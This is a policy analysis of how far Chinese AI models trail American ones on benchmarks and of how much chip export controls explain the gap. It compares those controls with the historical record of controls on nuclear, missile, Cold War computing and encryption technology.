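The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

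To put all the results on one scale, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then converts them to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good:

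10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

V4 performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. The same report was more modest in its text. It said V4 was roughly three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). CAISI had committed itself to its set of benchmarks in advance, and its results varied a great deal:

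| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly not | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 78% |

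A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are more trustworthy. But the largest difference in the table is on a public hacking test, so leaked questions cannot fully explain why the differences vary between tests. A test can also be too easy to show which model is better, as in school mathematics, where both models get nearly everything right.

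CAISI found the same pattern in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out the previous December, a gap of six months.

The gap seems to be smaller in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated attacks. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind. AISI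 did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs website code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while the strongest American models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

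Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, covers a longer period. On it, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also has an index for hacking alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

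### Claims that China has nearly caught up

Most claims of near parity compare test scores at a single moment. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, using the LiveBench benchmark, measured a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was 3%, the smallest on record.

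The October figure compares a score of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model with 83.4 for Anthropic's best. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger. Neither percentage measures how long DeepSeek would need to catch up. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) adds that only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

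Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) six days before the two governments published their hacking results for Kimi K3. Axios based the headline on Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see, on Arena, a site where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. The Arena ranking and the hacking results can both be right, because a model can design attractive web pages and still be poor at breaking into a browser.

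By November the gap appeared to have widened. The research firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. In September the best open-weight model had been only three points behind the leader on that index, according to a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index's tests, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point gap is new. American companies had also just released much stronger models.

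### What a gap in months leaves out

A gap in months normally measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. Someone preparing for a dangerous ability to spread would find it more useful to know when the follower will reach the leaders' current level, but that is a forecast. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes the two and, like most such studies, measures the first.

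The two can differ a lot after a sudden advance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 57% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32% three months later. AISI's estimate of four to seven months applies to catching up with models from before that advance, and AISI warns that it does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the gap also depends on the date of the comparison, because developers release models at irregular intervals and measured progress therefore moves in jumps. For example, Epoch AI's Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open-weight models had been four months, or eight points, behind since January. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September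 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The figures probably differ because a new American model widens the gap in points immediately, while a backward-looking gap in months grows only as time passes.

SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes these movements as a cycle. One laboratory makes an advance, the others work out how, and the gap closes until the next advance. By its measurements, open models have taken half as long to catch up in each generation as in the one before. This cycle could produce a small gap in summer and a large one in November even if export policy had not changed.

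Most comparisons, including CAISI's trend lines, also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. An American developer that keeps a stronger model for its own research has a larger lead than these comparisons show, though a Chinese developer could also be holding one back.

### How quickly a follower can catch up

A follower with fewer chips can still catch up with today's frontier, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given level of ability requires. Suppose that today's best model took an amount of compute C to train, and that a follower can afford only C/k. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, after t years it will be C/gᵗ. The follower can train an equally good model when

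C/gᵗ = C/k, which gives t = ln k ÷ ln g

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (k = 10) would need 2.1 years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and about seven months if g is 60. The table also gives the time in months for two other ratios. Epoch AI's estimates of national shares imply that the United States has about seven times China's compute, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16.

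| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| 16 | 30 | 14 | 8 |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of compute, halving a follower's compute adds ln 2 ÷ ln g years, which is nearly eight months if g is 3 but only two months if g is 60. A government therefore needs a good estimate of g to predict how much delay tighter chip controls would add.

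No such estimate exists. The range of 3 to 60 comes from studies that Barnett cites, and they do not all measure the same thing. The highest figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which measures progress in catching up with models that were at the frontier when they came out. A critic replied that a few wasteful models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, account for most of the result. Their developers made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so later developers could match them with much less. Without those models, the critic would expect a figure close to earlier, lower estimates. For a follower, g is therefore probably high when the leader used inefficient methods and much lower when the leader already uses the best ones.

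The formula also assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed. If it grows by a factor of h each year, the time falls to ln k ÷ (ln g + ln h). With k = 10 and g = 3, a follower whose compute triples every year would catch up with today's frontier in about one year instead of two. Copying can shorten the time further. But a follower may learn about new methods late, and no single Chinese company can use all of China's chips for one training run.

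Better algorithms help the leader too, so the formula does not mean that the follower catches up. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of ability, from a "performance effect", which lets each developer do more with the compute it has. The developer with the most compute therefore tends to discover new abilities first. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold if both sides gain equally from a new technique. Chip controls can keep China behind for years, even if it gains every ability it lacks today within months.

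### How much of the gap do the controls cause?

Measuring how much the controls have held back Chinese developers would require knowing how good their models would have been without them. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't show this because it starts in 2023, after the first major chip restrictions. There is also no similar country without the restrictions to compare China with.

McGuire, the former US official, argues in CFR's collection that the controls helped produce the American lead of about seven months, and that closing the loopholes could extend it to years. Under the formula, if compute were the only difference, a two-year lead would require the leader to have g² times as much of it. That is nine times as much if g is 3, 100 times if g is 10, and 3,600 times if g is 60. Stricter chip controls could therefore produce a lead of years if algorithms improve slowly, but probably not if they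 improve quickly.

Distillation makes the effect of the controls harder to see. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap. Based on compute alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, but the measured gap is 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit to having four times as many chips. That fits the formula, since going from a sixteenth of the leader's compute to a quarter would halve the lag.

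This estimate depends on the figures for compute and algorithms. With a ratio of 16, better algorithms could explain a gap of six and a half months only if g were about 170, far above published estimates, so something like copying would have to explain the rest. With a ratio of seven, g would have to be only about 36, and better algorithms could explain the gap without copying. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also notes that training on another model's answers does not always improve a model. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and attributes it to original changes to the model's architecture.

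A lack of money is the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence says a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models could keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030. Such companies might have fallen behind even without the controls.

But a shortage of chips also reduces what a company can earn. Less than two days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because its computers were close to capacity, NDTV reports. DeepSeek has said it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. These are the clearest statements Chinese developers have made about their shortage, and both are about running finished models. They do not show that the companies lacked the compute to train better ones, although a company that has to turn customers away has less money for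 its next training run.

The effects of talent and chips are similarly hard to separate. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, says that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers and that compute limits their ability to keep up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes a weaker position. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian adds that researchers in China have less freedom to try new ideas because compute is scarce. The controls may therefore explain some of the difficulty Chinese laboratories have in recruiting researchers.

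Data probably matters more than people assume. Chinese and American developers train their models on largely the same internet data, but they increasingly improve them afterwards with specialised examples and exercises. Qian considers China's industry for producing such material much less developed. Export controls on chips did not cause this difference. Electricity is a less plausible explanation for the gap, because China generates about twice as much as the United States.

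Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks American companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies accept somewhat weaker models that need less compute. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Opus got further. McGuire suspects that subsidies and distillation also keep DeepSeek's prices low.

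If the controls led Chinese developers to invent methods they would otherwise have missed, the controls have held China back less than the compute figures suggest. Any such gain for China is limited, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods and American developers can use them with far more chips. McGuire interprets V4 as a sign that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace with American ones in efficiency.

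The controls have probably set Chinese models back by several months, since chips affect training, revenue and recruitment. China's smaller AI revenues and weaker supply of specialised data also contribute to the gap. But a small gap does not show that the controls have failed, as Lea's comments on the LiveBench scores imply, because copying and rented American chips may be hiding part of their effect.

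### Reports of delays since November 2026

The closest thing to an experiment began in late 2026, when Chinese developers faced stronger defences against distillation and new limits on renting chips. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had improved their safeguards, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but one of those people said the rental limits could delay it until early 2027 or later.

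Moonshot depends more on rented chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company normally leaves six months between major models, and that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Chips available in China could not make up the shortfall. In that case, Kimi K4 might appear around the middle of 2027.

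Both companies are already adapting. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, or weights. The company says it can match models about three to four times as large. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. According to one of Reuters' sources, it has also begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's become harder to copy.

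These accounts all come from anonymous sources, and a company that is late with a product may prefer to blame American policy. The rental rule has also probably had little effect so far, because data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February to comply. It can hardly be the main reason that GLM-5.5 missed a November release, and it cannot explain the 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index that month. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if the defences against distillation hold, but cites no study for this.

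On Moonshot's usual schedule, Kimi K4 would come out in January 2027, before that deadline. A release then would be weak evidence of whether the rule works, since Moonshot could have trained the model on chips it was still allowed to rent. The models that Chinese developers train after February will be a better test, if evaluators can tell the effect of fewer chips from the effect of less copying.

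## What did controls on nuclear, missile and Cold War technology achieve?

The United States has restricted AI chips for only four years, which is too short to show what denial achieves in the long run. Controls on nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and Cold War computers have much longer records, and they also covered dual-use technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs, and a rocket that launches satellites can carry a warhead.

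A control can stop a government from ever getting a technology it wants, delay it by some years, or make it pay more or accept something worse with little or no delay. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the control. They also have to exclude governments that never wanted the technology, because these look like successes in a simple count.

A delay can turn into prevention if the government loses interest. Suppose a government has a 5% chance each year of abandoning its programme, and a control delays it by ten years. The chance that it gives up during those ten years is

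1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A government that will never give up simply gets the technology ten years later.

### Nuclear weapons

In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy described a possible world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Only four had them in 1963. Nine have them today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

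The difference between the 25 nuclear-armed states Kennedy warned of and today's nine does not measure what controls achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of forecasts and found most of them far too pessimistic. Early forecasters looked mainly at which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to.

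Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Sokolski (2021), in *Has the NPT's Future Run Out?*, counts 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, all have nuclear weapons.

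Supplier governments added controls of their own. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either is usually the hardest part of building one. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to limit sales of technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel (The Jordan Times, *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*).

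Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round such guidelines. He worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium company Urenco, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, and bought many of the parts from European companies. From 1987 to 2002 Pakistan, with Khan's help, passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme that December. Pakistan was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so none of this trade needed the group's consent.

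*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) tests how much "sensitive" foreign help mattered between 1945 and 2000. Sensitive help means bomb designs, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or assistance in building plants to make that material. Such help can save years of trial and error. A centrifuge spins at about 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often lose control of it. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working.

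Kroenig estimated each country's hazard, which is the chance that it gets the bomb in a given year if it does not already have one. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, the model gave sensitive help a coefficient of 2.093. Help therefore multiplied the hazard by

e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

This might only mean that governments that want the bomb seek help. Kroenig therefore repeated the test on the 18 countries that had a weapons programme. The coefficient fell to 1.478, which still multiplies the hazard by about 4.4. Restricting the test to these countries removes much, but not all, of the effect of demand, since the most determined governments may also have searched hardest for a supplier.

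The result is also imprecise. The standard error of the second estimate is 0.694, so the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 17. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, and six of them did so without sensitive help. Of the twelve countries that received such help, only China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have ever built a bomb.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that even ordinary help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, made a weapons programme more likely. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion: countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb, because the programmes attract monitoring and make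 the countries more vulnerable to sanctions. The two studies measure different things. Fuhrmann studied agreements, which can give a country expertise, while Miller studied energy programmes, which can give it a working power industry that sanctions could damage.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that supply controls have lost most of their effectiveness. The basic gas centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and Kemp thinks nearly all states could now build one without foreign help or controlled goods. A secret centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect. Kemp's evidence comes from the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and from declassified American and British studies.

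In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technical barrier to building a nuclear bomb disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that most countries able to build one chose not to. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not build bombs. Kemp concludes that governments should address the reasons countries want the bomb, such as threats from their neighbours and the prestige it brings.

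Other ways of enriching uranium have stayed difficult. Acton notes in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the United States gave up its laser enrichment programme after 27 years and more than $2 billion. But this does little to weaken Kemp's case, because a government needs only one method that works. A better objection is that Iran, Libya and North Korea turned to Pakistan for centrifuge technology that Kemp thinks they could have developed themselves. They presumably expected to save time, which suggests that controls could still delay them. Kemp accepts that controls can hurt badly run programmes, because a shortage of parts makes it even harder to manage the research. Libya, and possibly Iraq, struggled with this.

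Controls on supply are also easier to defend when sanctions back them up. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that American sanctions have failed to halt existing weapons programmes since the late 1970s but have deterred governments from starting new ones. Counting only the cases in which sanctions were imposed leaves out the governments that were deterred. Suppose twenty governments want the bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade or protection, so the threat of sanctions deters them from starting. Five isolated governments start anyway, and sanctions stop one of them. The recorded success rate is one in five, although the policy has kept 16 of the 20 governments from getting the bomb.

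Miller supports this with statistics for 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea had agreed to buy a plant from France for extracting plutonium, but cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States threatened its reactor financing and hinted that the alliance was at risk. France was willing to sell and South Korea had wanted the plant, but the American threats gave South Korea more to lose by going ahead. The same threat would have meant little to North Korea, which had no American alliance to lose.

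Alliances can also reduce a country's desire for nuclear weapons. In Kroenig's full model, countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the result is statistically weak. The result was weaker still among countries that already had a weapons programme, as one would expect if allies mainly influence whether a government starts one.

The case for inspection is strong, but Iran shows how much inspection depends on the government being inspected. Before June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Uranium at 60% has already been through most of the enrichment needed to reach 90%, the level needed for a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are the type a bomb needs. Ignoring losses, reaching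 60% means removing all but 12 of the 1,000, and reaching 90% means removing only four more.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. It still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

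Iran's progress toward a nuclear weapon has been far slower than some people feared. Kroenig cited a 2007 American intelligence estimate that Iran might be able to produce nuclear weapons as early as 2009, and SIPRI still does not count it as a nuclear power. Export controls are part of the reason, but so are sabotage, the 2015 agreement that limited enrichment, air strikes and Iran's own choice to stop short of a bomb.

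Egypt is the closest example of a country that suppliers stopped. From the 1960s it asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help, and both refused. But Kroenig's own list of cases shows that France helped Egypt with plutonium in 1980. By then Egypt had also made peace with Israel and become a close American partner, so it had less reason to want a bomb. Supply controls probably delayed governments that kept trying, such as Pakistan and North Korea, but did not stop them. Alliances, the treaty and the threat of sanctions did more to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low, because they persuaded most capable countries not to try.

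### Ballistic missiles

In 1987 the United States and six allies created the Missile Technology Control Regime, which now has 35 members. They agree on a list of goods, and each member applies it through its own export laws. The strictest rule covers complete rockets and large drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders chose 500 kg because a country's first nuclear warhead would probably weigh at least that much. Members are supposed to refuse almost all sales of such rockets and may not sell factories for making them. They judge most parts and materials case by case.

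The Missile Technology Control Regime is much weaker than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has no inspectors, countries outside it have promised nothing, and it does not offer them rocket technology in return for giving up missiles.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's best-known success is the cancellation of the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt in the 1980s, with money from Iraq. The designers wanted it to carry about 500 kg roughly 1,000 km. A network of European companies supplied much of the expertise. In 1988 American agents arrested a rocket engineer in California who was trying to send Egypt a carbon material used in missile nozzles. Western governments pressured the European suppliers, and Egypt withdrew. Argentina cancelled the missile in the early 1990s, let other countries destroy parts of it, and joined the regime in 1993.

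Argentina's decision was also political. The military government that began the work had fallen, the country was deeply in debt, and President Carlos Menem wanted good relations with Washington. Controls delayed the Condor and raised its cost when Argentina had less use for it. Iraq is a better test of whether restricting supply works, because it still wanted the missile. It had built much of the plant for making the solid fuel but had no working Condor when the 1991 Gulf War began. Meanwhile, it extended the range of its Soviet Scud missiles by lengthening them and using smaller warheads, and fired these at Iran and later at Israel.

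Scuds also gave North Korea a way to build missiles before the regime existed. It obtained a few from Egypt around 1980, took them apart and was testing its own copies by 1984. It then developed a larger missile, the Nodong, and sold missiles and technology to Iran and Pakistan. Iran's Shahab-3 is based on the Nodong. None of these countries was a member of the regime, so its rules did not bind the seller or the buyer.

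Both programmes kept going. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile in 2017, and SIPRI reports that it unveiled a solid-fuel one, the Hwasong-20, in 2025. Iran has fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel since 2024. The regime may have slowed North Korea, which took 33 years to get from its first Scud copy to an intercontinental missile, while the Soviet Union took nine years from its copy of the German V-2. But the Soviet Union was far richer and had captured German engineers, so nobody can attribute the whole difference to controls. United Nations investigators also found ordinary foreign electronic parts in a North Korean rocket launched in 2012, many of them not covered by any export rule.

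The delay is easier to measure in India's case because India never stopped wanting the technology. In 1991 it agreed to buy rocket engines that burn supercooled fuel, and the technology to make them, from Russia. The United States objected under the missile regime and imposed sanctions. In 1993 Russia withdrew the technology but still sold India some finished engines. India first flew its own such engine successfully in 2014. The denial probably delayed it by a decade or more.

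The engine was for launching satellites, however, and would have suited a missile poorly because its fuel takes hours to load. India's Agni missiles, which first flew in 1989, use solid fuel, and in 2012 India tested one with a range of about 5,000 km. The controls delayed the civilian programme by many years while the military one carried on. The Agni's record does not suggest that restrictions on other parts stopped it, though supporters of the regime can reply that they slowed it.

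The main dispute about the Missile Technology Control Regime is over why countries such as Argentina, South Africa and Brazil gave up missile projects and joined it. They may have stopped because they could not get parts, or because they were becoming democracies with closer ties to the West and no longer needed the missiles. Most of them changed course within a few years of a change of government, which suggests the reason was political. The regime still helped, because it gave the new governments clear rules to accept and, in return, made it easier for them to buy space technology.

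### CoCom and Soviet computing

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members were most NATO countries, Japan and, later, Australia. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use technology, including computers and machine tools. CoCom had no treaty, and all members had to agree before one of them could sell a listed product as an exception.

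Computers became one of the most important controlled items. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, which had come out in 1964. The copies went into production in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced a successor. Copying gave Soviet factories a proven design and a large stock of software, but it committed them to trailing IBM by several years. Historians still argue about how much of the lag came from this decision and how much from CoCom.

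Soviet agents also bought or stole machines. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer on their way to the Soviet Union. Smuggling provided useful samples, but a country cannot easily equip its factories and universities this way, and a computer is less useful without spare parts or a service engineer.

Without Western suppliers, East Germany spent heavily on making its own memory chips and presented a one-megabit chip in 1988. In October 1989 its chief planner told the Communist leadership that the country's microelectronics cost several times the international level to produce and needed subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year. East Germany had obtained the technology, but only in small quantities and for more than it could afford.

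CoCom explains at most part of the lag. Soviet factories had little competition, and planners rewarded them more for meeting output targets than for quality. Soviet cars and household appliances were also well behind Western ones, although CoCom did not restrict most such goods. The Soviet Union kept up in nuclear weapons and rockets despite even tighter controls, because it gave them its best engineers and first claim on materials. Russia did not become a major chipmaker after CoCom closed in 1994, but this is only weak evidence that its problems were internal, since its economy was collapsing at the time. CoCom probably delayed Soviet computing by some years and raised its cost, while central planning made the delay longer.

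The most famous breach came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ships' propellers. Norway's Kongsberg supplied the control systems. The sellers described the machines in their export papers as simpler models that did not need CoCom's approval. An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal told CoCom about the sale in 1985, but the Japanese government at first found nothing wrong.

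American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to find. Some Soviet submarines had already become quieter before the machines arrived, partly because a spy ring in the US Navy had revealed how easily the Americans were tracking them. The sale may therefore have done less damage than Congress believed. It still showed that one dishonest licence application could undo years of restraint by every other member. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

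The allies argued about CoCom almost from the beginning. At the 1963 press conference, a reporter told Kennedy that the four main Western European allies had quadrupled their trade with the Soviet Union in eight years. Kennedy said that many allies depended on trade, so there was "always" pressure to weaken the list, but that NATO members had generally observed it. It was easier for the United States to be stricter because it sold so little to the Soviet Union.

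The worst dispute came in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan tried to stop a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe and extended American controls to European companies that used American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions after five months, and the pipeline opened. The United States claims similar authority over goods made abroad under its foreign direct product rule for chips. That rule has worked better so far, partly because Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan depend more on American security and technology than Western Europe's gas buyers did on American turbine parts.

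### What helped controls work

The three sets of controls had very different advantages:

| | Nuclear weapons | Missiles | CoCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Less so once Scuds had spread | Advanced computers and machine tools |
| Agreement among suppliers | Broad from the 1970s, but not Pakistan or North Korea | Members only | Strong, with frequent disputes |
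| Inspection | Yes, if the government allows it | None | Little after a sale |
| Offered in return | Civilian technology, and protection for US allies | Space technology for some new members | Almost nothing |
| Effect on governments that kept trying | Mostly delay | Higher cost and some delay | Delay and higher cost |

Controls are easier to enforce when they cover a scarce physical input, because inspectors and customs officers can look for it. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can easily miss centrifuge drawings carried in a suitcase. AI chips are likewise easier to track than model weights, and they come from fewer suppliers than controlled nuclear goods. But the Khan network became dangerous because a country that had relied on smuggling became a supplier itself. If China begins to export its own AI chips in large numbers, an agreement among the present suppliers will no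 longer be enough to keep such chips from Russia or Iran.

The chip controls largely lack the inspections used in the nuclear system. Belfield's proposal to sell chips only to countries with certified rules for frontier AI would add them. Iran's case suggests that such inspections would work best in countries that wanted to keep buying chips, since a country that already had enough could expel the inspectors.

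An offer matters because it changes what a government wants as well as what it can get. Miller (2019) argues that a government will accept a bargain only if relief from sanctions is prompt and meaningful. The 2015 agreement with Iran became a warning that such relief can be reversed. The United States withdrew from the agreement and restored sanctions in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. The Chinese government drew a similar lesson from US reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip.

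The biggest difference between AI and the earlier cases is demand. Most countries can do without nuclear weapons, particularly if an ally protects them, and Argentina could give up the Condor missile without much harm to its economy. China is very unlikely to lose interest in AI, because it wants it for its factories and hospitals as well as its army and police. A ten-year delay gave Argentina time to change its mind, but China would probably use a similar delay to build more of its own chips.

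## What did controls on encryption, spyware and armed drones achieve?

Nuclear weapons need material that few countries can make, but encryption software can be copied for free, and governments can buy spyware and armed drones from competing sellers. In those ways the three technologies resemble AI models more than AI chips. Controls on spyware are also the closest precedent in purpose, because governments justified them on human rights grounds.

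### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, the United States classified it as a munition because almost all the buyers were armed forces. An exporter needed a State Department licence for each named customer, and the department could refuse even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere.

Export controls on encryption became a burden once banks and other businesses began connecting their computers. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) points out that a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. The government therefore could not separate civilian products from military ones by the strength of their encryption.

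It tried to do so anyway. In 1992 it agreed to approve exports quickly if the software used keys of no more than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key, the American standard since 1977, takes

2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

times as much work to break. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. It would have needed about 5,500 years for a 56-bit key.

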